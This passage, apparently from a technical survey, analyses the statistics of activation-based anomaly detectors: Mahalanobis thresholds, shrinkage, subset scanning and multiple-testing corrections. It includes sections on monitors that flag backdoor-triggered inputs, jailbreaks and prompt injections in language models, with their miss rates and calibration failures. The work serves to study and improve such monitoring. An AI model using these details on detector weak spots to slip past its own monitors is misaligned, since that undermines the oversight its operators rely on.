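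For any dataset, the inputs used for fitting have an average squared distance of exactly d(n − 1)/n, where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of those inputs. Here the average is 999.5. If the activations are Gaussian, the threshold will be about 1,075. But by the earlier formula, fresh normal inputs have an average squared distance of about 2,004, with a standard deviation of about 127. The detector therefore flags almost every normal input, because the threshold is more than seven standard deviations below their average.

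The trusted inputs look too ordinary because each of them helped determine the mean and covariance, which a fresh input did not. A trusted input that lies far out in some direction increases the estimated variance in that direction, which reduces its own distance. With only 1,001 trusted inputs in 1,000 dimensions, this effect is so strong that all of them are exactly the same distance from the mean.

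The error shrinks as the trusted set grows, as the table shows for Gaussian activations in 1,000 dimensions.

| Trusted inputs | Average squared distance, inputs used for fitting | Average squared distance, fresh normal inputs | False positive rate when the designer aims for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,004 | Nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,251 | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,111 | About 57% |
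| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | About 2% |

Estimation error is a different problem from searching many directions. Even with the true mean and covariance, a normal input would have an average squared distance of 1,000 because the detector searches every direction, and more data can't reduce that. With 2,000 trusted inputs, estimation error adds another 1,000, which more data would reduce but a correction for the number of directions would not.

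The designer can get a valid threshold by scoring normal inputs that were not used in the fit. With 2,000 inputs for fitting, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would be about 2,300. The detector would still lose some power, because its estimates remain inaccurate. To have an even chance of raising an alarm, a shift in a random direction has to be about 10 standard deviations when the covariance is known and about 12.5 when it is estimated.

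AUROC does not reveal this error because all the test inputs, normal and anomalous, are fresh, so the inflation can leave their order almost unchanged. Johnston and colleagues mention that their datasets were small relative to the activation dimension, and for one score they had to discard the directions in which the trusted data did not vary. A threshold set on their trusted prompts could have flagged nearly every test prompt even on the arithmetic tasks, where the AUROC was close to 1.

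### Shrinkage

Most of the estimation error comes from directions in which the trusted inputs happen to vary too little. Suppose the 1,000 neurons are independent, each with a true variance of 1. With 2,000 inputs, the estimated variances along the eigenvectors of the estimated covariance matrix range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The detector divides each deviation by the square root of the estimated variance, so an ordinary deviation in the direction with the smallest estimate looks 3.4 times as large as it should.

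Shrinkage pulls the estimates back towards each other. A common version replaces the estimated covariance matrix S with

(1 − w)S + w·v·I,

where v is the average variance of the neurons, I is the identity matrix and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses w from the data, with the aim of minimising the expected squared error of the whole matrix. Shrinkage also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer inputs than dimensions.

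With w = 0.5, the smallest variance in the example rises from 0.09 to 0.54. The average squared distance becomes about 877 for the inputs used for fitting and 1,123 for fresh ones, so the gap is a quarter as large as before. Shrinkage makes the detector more accurate, but a 1% threshold set on the fitting data would still flag more than 99% of fresh normal inputs. The example also favours shrinkage, because the true covariance is the matrix the method shrinks towards.

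When neurons are correlated, shrinkage can hide inputs that break the correlation, which are the anomalies the full covariance matrix is used to catch. For the two neurons with a correlation of 0.9, a shrinkage weight of 0.5 halves the correlation to 0.45. The distance of the anomalous input (+2, −2) then falls from 8.9 to 3.8, while that of the ordinary input (+2, +2) rises from 2.1 to 2.3.

### Heavy tails

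A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The activations of SAE latents are an obvious example. A neuron's activations can also have heavy tails if they barely vary on most inputs but are occasionally huge.

Suppose 900 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are Gaussian. The other 100 have a standard deviation of 1 on most inputs, but each jumps to +100 or −100 on a random 0.1% of them. The jumps raise each of these neurons' overall standard deviation to about 3.3, so a jump is about 30 standard deviations from the mean and adds about 909 to the squared distance. The squared distance still averages 1,000 over all normal inputs, and the chi-squared threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 1,107. Inputs with no jumps typically have a squared distance of 909 and almost never exceed the threshold, but a single jump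 raises the squared distance to about 1,818, which is always above it. About 9.5% of normal inputs contain at least one jump, so the false positive rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

This happens even if the designer knows every mean and variance exactly. It gets worse when the designer estimates them from 200 trusted inputs, because about 82% of the jumping neurons never jump in those inputs. Their estimated standard deviation is then about 1, so the first jump by one of these neurons adds around 10,000 to the squared distance.

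Setting the threshold on fresh normal inputs restores the 1% rate but greatly reduces the detector's power. The threshold rises to about 1,880, which is higher than the scores of most inputs with one jump. An anomaly on an input without jumps then needs a shift of about 31 standard deviations in the Gaussian neurons to have a 50% chance of being detected, compared with about 10 if every neuron were Gaussian. Capping each neuron's contribution to the score would reduce this loss of power but make the detector less sensitive to anomalies confined to a single neuron.

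### A detector with a 10% target

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) set a target false positive rate and measured how close their detector came to it. The detector is fitted entirely on 200 clean examples and works in five steps.

1. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's, which gives the change between them.
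2. It computes the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of each change, using each dimension's mean and standard deviation on the clean examples.
3. It standardises each layer's distance by the mean and standard deviation of that layer's distances on the same examples.
4. It combines the standardised distances from all layers into a single Mahalanobis distance, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
5. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 90th percentile of the scores on the clean examples.

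Combining layers reduces the number of dimensions from thousands to between 28 and 48, depending on the model, but estimation error still matters. With 48 dimensions and 200 examples, a covariance matrix estimated without shrinkage would give fresh Gaussian data an average squared distance of 64 instead of 48.

The detector uses every layer because no single layer worked in every case. Min and colleagues tested 14 backdoors on each of four models, and the most informative layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 45. On Qwen2.5-7B, a version that monitored only the third-from-last layer missed an average of 14.2% of triggered inputs, and 70% for one backdoor, while the version that used all layers missed an average of 0.9%. On Gemma-2, the single layer did slightly better, missing 0.1% compared with 0.7%, but an operator who doesn't know the backdoor can't tell whether that layer will be enough.

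Min and colleagues set the threshold by leave-one-out calibration. For each of the 200 clean examples, they refitted the detector on the other 199 and scored the one left out, so the detector never scored an example it had been fitted on. A threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores should give a false positive rate of about 10%, but the observed rates were higher.

| Model | Backdoor tests (average) | Jailbreak tests | Prompt-injection tests |
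|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.0% | 15–17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.8% | 17.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2% | 16.5% | 13–14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.7% | 22.0% | 15–19% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model has to process.)

Min and colleagues attribute the excess to finite-sample variance with 200 examples. Random variation does contribute, since even a valid threshold set on 200 examples can miss its target by a few percentage points. But variation alone should produce rates both above and below 10%. Of the 56 combinations of model and backdoor, 53 had rates above 10%, one was at exactly 10% and two were below. One unlucky set of clean examples could have shifted many of these rates in the same direction. That explanation is less likely for the prompt-injection tests, which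 used five-fold cross-validation. Each example was used for calibration in four rounds and for testing in one, so the two groups were alike overall, yet all eight rates were between 13% and 19%.

The leave-one-out step suggests another explanation. As the paper describes it, Min and colleagues refit only the covariance matrix that combines the layers. They don't mention refitting the mean and standard deviation of each dimension or of each layer's distances. If these statistics came from all 200 examples, each "left-out" example influenced most of the detector that scored it. The scores would then be too low, which would make the threshold too low.

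For Gaussian activations, this would make the squared diagonal distance of a fresh input about 2% larger than that of a clean example used for fitting. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the averages would be 4,158 and 4,076. If the dimensions were independent, the difference would be nearly one standard deviation in every layer. Correlated dimensions would make it smaller relative to the standard deviation, while heavy tails could make it larger. Partial refitting therefore raises the false positive rate and could help explain the excess, but this is an inference from the paper's description, and the published code may refit more than the paper mentions. Refitting every stage for each left-out example would show how much of the excess comes from partial refitting.

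The detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered inputs, depending on the model. These averages leave out two backdoors that Min and colleagues excluded because the models misbehaved even on clean inputs. But at false positive rates of 12.5% to 15.7%, a service that receives 100,000 normal inputs a day would get 12,500 to 15,700 false alarms.

### Scoring inputs against similar trusted inputs

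A single mean and covariance describe varied trusted data poorly. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) instead compares each input with similar trusted inputs. The method relies on local sparsity, meaning that nearby inputs tend to activate many of the same SAE latents. Only a few of an SAE's thousands of latents matter in any one region.

The simpler of the two detectors groups the trusted inputs into 50 to 200 clusters by their latents. Of the 16,384 latents, it keeps only the 25 to 400 that fire most often across the trusted data. To score a new input, it finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the absolute differences between the input and that centre on the latents it kept.

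Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and treated jailbreaks, toxic language and requests for harmful content as anomalies. The table compares the clustered detector with the Mahalanobis distance. The last column shows how often the clustered detector flagged inputs from two new, harmless domains, at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe inputs.

| Model | AUROC, clustered latents | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Unsafe inputs caught at 5% false positives, clustered latents | Unsafe inputs caught at 5% false positives, Mahalanobis | Inputs from new harmless domains flagged, clustered latents |
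|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 28.7% | 26.4% | 92.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 67.5% | 45.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 45.7% | 40.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 42.9% | 45.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 53.5% | 42.1% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 26.4% | 64.1% | 62.2% |

AUROC is a poor guide to power here. The clustered detector has its highest AUROC on Llama 3, yet it catches far more unsafe inputs on Ministral. Neither detector is better on every model by either measure. A classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples does much better than both, catching 88% to 96% of unsafe inputs at the same false positive rate.

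Chen and colleagues set the threshold using the scores of the safe inputs in the test set, so the false-alarm rate on that set is 5% by construction. It doesn't show that the detectors can meet a target rate in use. They also chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which may favour settings that happened to suit their test data.

An average false-alarm rate of 5% can also hide very different rates for different kinds of normal input. Chen and colleagues looked at the 98 clusters on Llama 3 that contained at least ten safe test inputs. In 71 of them, the threshold was higher than every safe score, so there were no false alarms. In seven others, more than half of the safe inputs were flagged. A user whose ordinary requests fell into one of those seven clusters would set off alarms most of the time, even though the overall rate was on target.

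The new harmless domains were HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and a set of conversations in which people ask an assistant for help. Neither was in the trusted data, so alarms on these inputs are harmless outliers in the sense used here, although Chen and colleagues count them as false positives. They can outnumber real detections. On Qwen2 1.5B, the detector flagged 92% of the inputs from the new domains, and when Chen and colleagues pooled all the unsafe inputs, it caught almost none of them. (The 28.7% in the table gives the three categories of unsafe input equal weight, which presumably accounts for much of the difference.)

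To reduce these alarms, Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the inputs from the new domains. This worked because the two groups were concentrated in different clusters. The share of harmless inputs flagged in the new domains fell to between 0.2% and 4.1%, and the AUROC, which had been between 0.265 and 0.750 with the new domains included, rose to at least 0.962. But this version needs more than normal data. They also tested it on the same two domains that supplied the labels, so the results don't show how often it would flag harmless inputs from a third domain.

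## What happens when a detector searches for the most anomalous subset?

Scoring a whole layer can miss an anomaly confined to a few neurons, and checking neurons separately can miss one spread thinly over many. Subset scanning tries to catch both by searching for the group of neurons that looks most unusual on a given input. The method comes from work on problems such as finding disease outbreaks, and IBM researchers later applied it to neural networks. Computing a Mahalanobis distance implicitly involves the same kind of search.

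### From activations to a score

Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, describe the version that scores one input at a time. It starts with M normal inputs, the background set, and records every neuron's activation on each of them. If a neuron has activation x on a new input, its p-value is

p = (1 + number of background activations ≥ x) / (M + 1).

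With 800 background inputs, an activation higher than all of them gets a p-value of 1/801, or about 0.001. The formula works even if the activations don't follow a bell curve. On a normal input, the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, apart from rounding.

The p-values are no longer uniform when activations tie, which matters for SAE latents because most are zero on any given input. The formula gives a latent at zero a p-value of 1, since every background activation is at least as high. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) handle ties in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* by drawing a random p-value from the range that the tied activations cover.

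The next step scores a subset of neurons. Let N be the number of neurons in the subset and N_α the number whose p-values are at or below some level α. If the input is normal and nobody has searched for the subset, N_α should be about αN. Two common scores measure the excess. The Berk-Jones score is

N × KL(N_α/N, α), where KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)],

and the Higher Criticism score is

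(N_α − αN) / √[Nα(1 − α)].

The Berk-Jones score is a log-likelihood ratio. It compares how likely the data are if the probability of a p-value at or below α equals the proportion observed in the subset with how likely they are if that probability is α. The Higher Criticism score is the number of standard deviations by which N_α, the number of p-values in the subset at or below α, exceeds its expected value. Both scores are set to zero if N_α is no higher than expected. For example, if 10 out of 100 neurons have p-values of 0.01 or less, when one would be expected, the Berk-Jones score is 14.4 and the Higher Criticism score is 9.0.

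Finally, the scan maximises the score over all subsets and a range of levels. A low level is better for detecting an anomaly that strongly affects a few neurons, and a high level is better for one that slightly affects many. The maximum becomes the input's anomaly score, and the scan also returns the subset that produced it.

### Why the search is fast

The scan can find the highest-scoring subset of a 4,096-neuron layer by scoring only 4,096 of the 10^1,233 subsets. At a fixed level α, adding a neuron with a p-value at or below α raises the score, and adding any other neuron lowers it. The best subset at that level therefore contains exactly the neurons with p-values at or below α. Raising α changes this subset only when α reaches another p-value. So the best subset overall must consist of the k neurons with the smallest p-values, for some k, and the best level is the largest p-value among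 them. The scan can sort the p-values once and score the subset for each k.

For these subsets, N_α = N = k, so the Berk-Jones score simplifies to k ln(1/α) and the Higher Criticism score to √[k(1 − α)/α].

Daniel Neill showed in 2012 that this shortcut, known as linear-time subset scanning, works for a broad family of scores. Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data*, point out that for likelihood-ratio scores the shortcut depends on treating the data points as uncorrelated, so that each one contributes separately.

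A scan can also look for a group of inputs that share an anomaly. In *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021) hold the neurons fixed and find the highest-scoring subset of inputs by sorting, then hold those inputs fixed and find the highest-scoring subset of neurons. They alternate these steps until neither raises the score. The result may not be the highest score possible, so they repeat the search from several random starting points.

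### A normal input with eight neurons

Suppose a layer has eight independent neurons, and a normal input gives them p-values of 0.08, 0.19, 0.31, 0.46, 0.52, 0.68, 0.77 and 0.94. These are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for a normal input. The table shows the score for each k.

| Neurons in subset (k) | Largest p-value in subset (α) | Berk-Jones | Higher Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
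| 1 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 3.39 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 3.32 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3.51 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 3.11 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 3.27 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 2.31 | 1.68 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Berk-Jones selects the three neurons with the smallest p-values. Because the scan chooses both these neurons and the level 0.31 using the p-values, about 69% of normal inputs would get a maximum score at least this high. If someone had chosen the same neurons and level in advance, the probability that all three p-values would fall at or below 0.31 would be 0.31³, or 3%, which would look like reasonable evidence of an anomaly.

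Higher Criticism selects the single neuron with a p-value of 0.08 and gives it a score of 3.39. About 49% of normal inputs have at least one p-value that low among eight neurons, but a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by 3.39 standard deviations only 0.03% of the time. The score makes the result look too rare partly because a Gaussian is a poor approximation for a subset of one. Cintas and colleagues note that Higher Criticism tends to return small subsets with extreme p-values.

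The problem gets much worse in a full layer. With 4,096 independent neurons, about 4,096α of the p-values on a normal input fall below any level α, so the best Berk-Jones score at that level is about 4,096 × α ln(1/α). This is largest when α is about 0.37, so a normal input's most anomalous subset has around 1,500 neurons and a score of about 1,507. A test that treated this subset as chosen in advance would give a p-value of around 10⁻⁶⁵⁴.

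A designer who expects scores this large can set the threshold to allow for them, since they vary between normal inputs with a standard deviation of only about 31. But they can still hide a small anomaly. Suppose an anomaly gives ten neurons the smallest possible p-value, 1/801. On their own, those neurons would score 67. The scan will still choose the subset of about 1,500 neurons, and the anomaly will raise that subset's score by only about 6, or a fifth of a standard deviation. With a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the scan would catch fewer than 2% of such anomalies.

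Capping α makes a large difference here. If the scan considers only levels up to 0.01, it catches about 20% of these anomalies at the same false positive rate. But the scan then becomes worse at detecting weak effects spread over many neurons, so the designer has to guess what kind of anomaly to expect. Akinwande and colleagues set the cap at 0.5 in all their experiments and suggest that tuning it could improve detection.

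### Randomisation testing

Researchers usually find the threshold by repeating the whole search on data that contain no anomaly. Herlands and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps.

1. Generate many datasets under the null hypothesis.
2. Run the same search on each one and record its highest score.
3. Set the threshold at the quantile of those maxima that matches the target, such as the 95th percentile for a 5% false positive rate.

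In the example with eight neurons, this would put the Berk-Jones threshold at about 7.7. Someone who treated the three neurons as fixed in advance would use a threshold of 3.0, and more than two-thirds of normal inputs would raise an alarm.

The procedure works because the real score and each simulated score are the highest found by the same search. The search doesn't have to find the true maximum, as long as it uses the same algorithm every time. A poor algorithm reduces power but doesn't raise the false positive rate.

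The hard part is generating realistic null data. The simplest method is to draw every p-value independently from a uniform distribution, but neurons are correlated. Herlands and colleagues warn that assuming independence in correlated data leads to substantial false positive rates, because the scan flags shared fluctuations as anomalies. Even weak correlation can greatly increase false positives in a large layer. Suppose each neuron is marked 1 if its p-value falls below 0.37 and 0 otherwise, and the average correlation between two neurons' marks is 0.01. Across 4,096 neurons, this correlation raises the standard deviation of the scan's score from 31 to about 200. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate assuming independence would then flag over a third of normal inputs.

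Another method shuffles the observed data. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues, 2015) studies scans for an interval of unusually high values in a sequence. Shuffling the sequence breaks up any such interval, so the shuffled data show how high the scan's maximum would be by chance. The paper proves that for large samples this method has as much power as a test that uses the true null distribution, at least for a common family of distributions. But it points out that shuffling makes sense only if it changes which values can form a candidate subset.

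A scan over all subsets of neurons fails that condition. Shuffling one input's p-values among the neurons leaves the sorted list unchanged, so every shuffled dataset has exactly the same maximum score as the original. The test could never raise an alarm, however anomalous the input. For activations, the more natural source of null data is a set of held-out normal inputs, which keep the correlations between neurons. (Conformal calibration, the subject of a later section, takes this approach.)

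Randomisation also takes time. In a test by Cintas and colleagues on a desktop computer, one scan of 1,000 images took about four minutes. Repeating it 200 times would take around 14 hours, although the designer could reuse the resulting threshold for other groups of the same size.

### A valid alarm can point to the wrong subset

Randomisation testing controls how often the scan raises an alarm, but it doesn't make the scan choose the right subset. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (Wang, Neill and Chen, 2022) studied this problem in graphs such as social networks, where each node has a p-value and the scan looks for a connected group of nodes. The paper didn't test neural activations, but it used the same Berk-Jones score.

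The first simulation used uniform p-values on four graphs with between 1,000 and 21,363 nodes, so there was no anomaly to find. The highest expected Berk-Jones score ranged from 131.7 to 2,677 across the graphs. On all four, it came from a group containing almost all the nodes with p-values below 0.09, the largest of the three levels tested. An uncalibrated scan is therefore biased towards high levels and large groups, as in the example with 4,096 neurons.

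Wang and colleagues remedy this by changing the baseline in the Berk-Jones score. The ordinary score compares the proportion of low p-values in a group with α, the proportion expected in a random group. Their version replaces α with α′(N, α), the proportion expected in the best group of size N when there is no anomaly. They estimate α′ by running the search on 200 simulated datasets.

In one of their examples, they planted an anomaly in 100 nodes of a 7,066-node network, giving 75% of those nodes p-values below 0.01. The planted group had an ordinary Berk-Jones score of about 289. But the uncalibrated scan selected a group of 900 nodes, only 8% of which were part of the anomaly. This group scored about 1,100 because 74.4% of its p-values were below 0.09, compared with the 9% expected in a random group. Even in a network with no anomaly, though, the best group of that size would have 69.9%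 of its p-values below 0.09. Measured against that baseline, the group's calibrated score was only 4.47. The calibrated scan selected a group of 202 nodes with a score of 62.26.

They also compared ten methods on five real networks with planted anomalies of varying strength. They measured performance with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged nodes that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous nodes that are flagged). The calibrated scan averaged 0.603, and the best existing method averaged 0.451. The same search without calibration came second-worst, which is good evidence that the improvement came from calibration rather than a better search algorithm.

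A scan that uses a calibrated score still needs randomisation testing. The calibrated score accounts for the number of groups of each size, but the scan takes a maximum over sizes and levels, so Wang and colleagues use a second round of simulations to set the alarm threshold.

### Altered audio and generated images

Akinwande and colleagues looked for adversarial audio, meaning recordings with small changes that make a speech recogniser output text chosen by an attacker. They scanned four layers in each of two recognisers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. For DeepSpeech, they used 800 normal recordings as the background set and tested the scan on another 200 normal recordings and 90 altered ones. For Lingvo, they used 300 normal recordings as the background set and tested on another 100 normal recordings and 100 altered ones.

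| Recogniser and recordings | AUROC, best layer | AUROC, other three layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice | 0.973 | 0.158, 0.283, 0.903 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | 0.982 | 0.038, 0.527, 0.568 |
| Lingvo, LibriSpeech | 0.755 | 0.479, 0.491, 0.571 |

The best results are strong, but they depend heavily on the layer. At one layer, the AUROC was 0.038, which means that altered recordings almost always scored lower than normal ones. Since the scan raises an alarm only for high scores, it would catch almost no altered recordings at that layer. One layer was best on both DeepSpeech datasets, so choosing it was less likely to be luck. On Common Voice, though, the normal recordings came from the training set and the altered ones from the test set, so the scan may have partly detected the difference between those sets.

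The study reports only AUROC and sets no alarm threshold, so the false positive rate is unknown. The comparison between normal and altered recordings is still fair, because the scan searched both equally thoroughly.

Cintas and colleagues looked for images made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to generate images and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. The scan used the discriminator's activations, with 5,000 real images as the background set in most experiments. For fake faces from one GAN, the AUROC was 0.950 when the scan judged images one at a time. It was 0.999 when the scan judged whether a group of images contained any fakes. (*Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) applies a similar group scan to the activations of image generators, to characterise creative outputs rather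 than to detect fakes.)

The group scan also picks out which images are fake, but it did this less well when fakes were rare. In one layer, precision fell from 94.1% when half the images were fake to 48.3% when a tenth were, while recall stayed at 90% or above. Precision would fall anyway as fakes became rarer, but these figures imply that the share of real images flagged also rose, from about 6% to about 11%. That share would not rise with a threshold on each image's own score, but in a group scan, whether an image is flagged depends on the others in the group.

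This study also had no alarm threshold. It reports AUROC, precision and recall, and the scan returns a "most anomalous" subset even when every image in the group is real. However, Cintas and colleagues found that the neurons in that subset were inconsistent from one all-real group to the next, whereas groups with fakes produced more consistent patterns.

### False statements in a language model

Rateike and colleagues applied the group scan to OPT 6.7B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, and to BERT, an older and smaller model. They gave the models true and false statements about cities and tested whether the scan could find the false ones, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". Each test set had 800 statements, 80 of them false, and the background set contained only true statements. The researchers describe this task as detecting hallucinations, although the models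 didn't generate the statements.

The scan used Higher Criticism with levels from 0.05 to 0.5. Because false statements can push activations up or down, Rateike and colleagues tried two ways to cover both directions. In one, they scanned separately for high and low activations and flagged every statement that either scan returned. This method had a precision of 69.3% and a recall of 41.8% in OPT's layer 24. A classifier trained on labelled true and false statements about other topics had a precision of 27.4% and a recall of 75.2% in the same layer. The two scans together therefore flagged fewer true statements than the classifier but missed more false ones.

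This result is fragile. The precision had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across ten random test sets. In another table, the same method has a precision of only 19.1% with the same share of false statements, but the paper does not make clear which layer that figure comes from. On BERT, precision was close to the 10% that random flagging would achieve. When 10% of the text was anomalous, OPT's precision was 13–19% for toxic language and 10–13% for stereotypes.

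The other method used p-values that are small for both unusually high and unusually low activations. It ran the scan, removed the flagged statements, and scanned the rest again. The table shows the results in layer 24 by number of rounds. The last column follows from the paper's figures for recall and the share of all statements flagged.

| Rounds | Precision | False statements flagged | True statements flagged |
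|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 26.7% | 2% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 68.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 14.2% | 91.9% | 65% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 94.6% | 84% |

Rateike and colleagues used three rounds of scanning for their main results and flagged nearly half of the true statements. The first round found a real pattern, but later rounds increasingly returned ordinary statements, because a search always returns the highest-scoring subset, even if nothing in it is anomalous. Wang and colleagues describe the standard safeguard for repeated scans, which is to compare each new maximum with a threshold from randomisation testing and stop when the maximum falls below it. Rateike and colleagues didn't use such a test or control the false alarm rate. They reported precision and recall, and suggested stopping when the anomaly score drops. A drop shows that the remaining statements are less anomalous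 than those already removed, but not whether they still score higher than a set of true statements would.

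## Which multiple-testing corrections fit activation detectors?

Many detectors don't search over subsets but compute a fixed list of scores for each input, such as one per layer, and turn each score into a p-value. There are several standard rules for deciding whether such a list contains evidence of an anomaly. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how the p-values depend on each other, and correlated activations violate some of those assumptions.

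### Six rules

Suppose a detector produces K p-values for one input, sorted from smallest, p(1), to largest, p(K), and the designer wants a false positive rate of at most α.

Bonferroni's rule raises an alarm if the smallest of the K p-values, p(1), is at most α/K. Each test rejects a normal input with probability at most α/K, so the probability that at least one of the K tests rejects it is at most K × α/K = α. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on detecting watermarks in AI-generated text, gives this argument and notes that it doesn't require the tests to be independent or their scores to have identical distributions.

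Holm's rule starts with Bonferroni's comparison but continues after a rejection. It compares p(2) with α/(K − 1), then p(3) with α/(K − 2), and stops at the first p-value that is too large. It also works under any dependence between the p-values. Because the first comparison is the same, the two rules raise alarms on exactly the same inputs. Holm's rule helps only after an alarm, when a reviewer wants to know which layers were unusual.

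Šidák's rule raises an alarm if p(1) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K), which gives a false positive rate of exactly α if the p-values are independent. With five p-values and a 5% target, the threshold is 0.0102, only slightly above Bonferroni's 0.01. Because the thresholds are so close, Bonferroni's argument still keeps the false positive rate below 5.13% if the p-values are not independent.

Simes's rule sorts the K p-values and raises an alarm if the i-th smallest is at most iα/K for any i. Its false positive rate is exactly α when the p-values are independent and at most α under positive dependence, which roughly means that a low p-value in one layer makes low p-values elsewhere more likely. Under other kinds of dependence, the rate can be as high as α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which is 2.3 times the target for five p-values and 8.9 times for 4,096.

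Fisher's rule adds up the evidence. It computes

T = −2(ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)

and compares T with a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. This comparison requires independence. Fisher's rule is good at detecting anomalies that make many layers slightly unusual, while Bonferroni's and Simes's rules are better when a few layers are very unusual.

The Westfall-Young method learns the dependence from data. It is the randomisation test from the previous section, applied to a list of scores. If M is the largest of the input's K scores and M_b is the largest in the b-th of B datasets that contain no anomaly, the corrected p-value is

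(1 + number of datasets with M_b ≥ M) / (B + 1).

The K scores in each dataset have to stay together so that the maxima reflect the correlations between the scores. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) does this when it looks for the layer of a language model where replacing the activations most changes the model's answers. It creates null data by randomly flipping the signs of the measured changes, and applies each flip to all 32 layers at once.

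### One input, five layers

Suppose an input has p-values of 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.45 in five layers, and the target false positive rate is 5%. The table shows each rule's result as a combined p-value.

| Rule | Dependence allowed | Combined p-value | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Any | 0.060 | No |
| Holm | Any | 0.060 | No |
| Šidák | Independence | 0.059 | No |
| Simes | Independence or positive dependence | 0.045 | Yes |
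| Fisher | Independence | 0.0014 | Yes |
| Westfall-Young, independent layers | Learned from data | 0.059 | No |
| Westfall-Young, layers with a correlation of 0.8 | Learned from data | 0.033 | Yes |

(The last row assumes Gaussian scores and the same correlation between every pair of layers.)

Simes's rule raises an alarm because the second-smallest p-value, 0.018, is below 2 × 0.05/5 = 0.02. Westfall-Young's result for the same five p-values depends on how correlated the layers are, because correlated layers give a normal input fewer independent chances to look unusual. Holm's rule gives the same result as Bonferroni's at a 5% target, but at 10% it identifies three layers as unusual, while Bonferroni's identifies two.

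### Why correlated layers break Fisher's threshold

Fisher's result looks by far the strongest, but Fisher's method treats the three low p-values as independent evidence. If the layers are correlated, these p-values partly repeat the same evidence. With a correlation of 0.8 between Gaussian scores, about 4.5% of normal inputs would have a Fisher statistic at least this large, compared with 0.14% under the chi-squared distribution.

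In the extreme case where all layers always have the same p-value, a Fisher test of five layers with a 1% target raises an alarm whenever that p-value is below 0.098, so the false positive rate is 9.8%. The rate rises with the number of layers, reaching 23% with 32, because the test counts the same evidence once per layer.

Fisher's test can be made safe under any dependence, but this makes it much less sensitive. Its statistic depends only on the geometric mean of the p-values, and Vovk and Wang showed that e (about 2.72) times the geometric mean is always a valid p-value. For the five layers above, this gives 0.15, more than 100 times Fisher's original figure.

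Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between layers in the image classifiers they studied, especially near the output. In one network, even distant layers were correlated. They kept Fisher's statistic but replaced its standard threshold with one estimated from normal images.

### Calibrating the combined score

In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) presented a detector for images unlike those a classifier was trained on. They worked with convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels. Each channel is a grid of neurons that responds to one visual pattern at different positions in the image. The detector, called MaSF (for Max-Simes-Fisher), works in four steps.

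1. It takes the largest activation in each channel and finds its p-value by comparing it with training images of the class that the network predicts. Both unusually high and unusually low values count.
2. It combines the p-values of all channels in a layer with Simes's formula.
3. It combines the layers with Fisher's statistic.
4. It compares that statistic with the statistics of held-out normal images from the same class.

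The last step makes the detector valid. The earlier steps can ignore dependence because they treat the new image and the held-out ones the same way. Correlation can still reduce power, since it makes Fisher's statistic vary more between normal images. Haroush and colleagues grouped layers with low correlation, then applied Fisher's formula within each group and Simes's across groups, but this improved the results only marginally.

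The guarantee also depends on which classes the detector compares an image against. If it raises an alarm only when an image looks unusual for every class, the false positive rate is at most α. If it checks only the predicted class, as MaSF does, a normal image that the network misclassifies may look unusual for the class it was wrongly assigned. With α set to 5% and a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, the proven limit rises to 9.75%.

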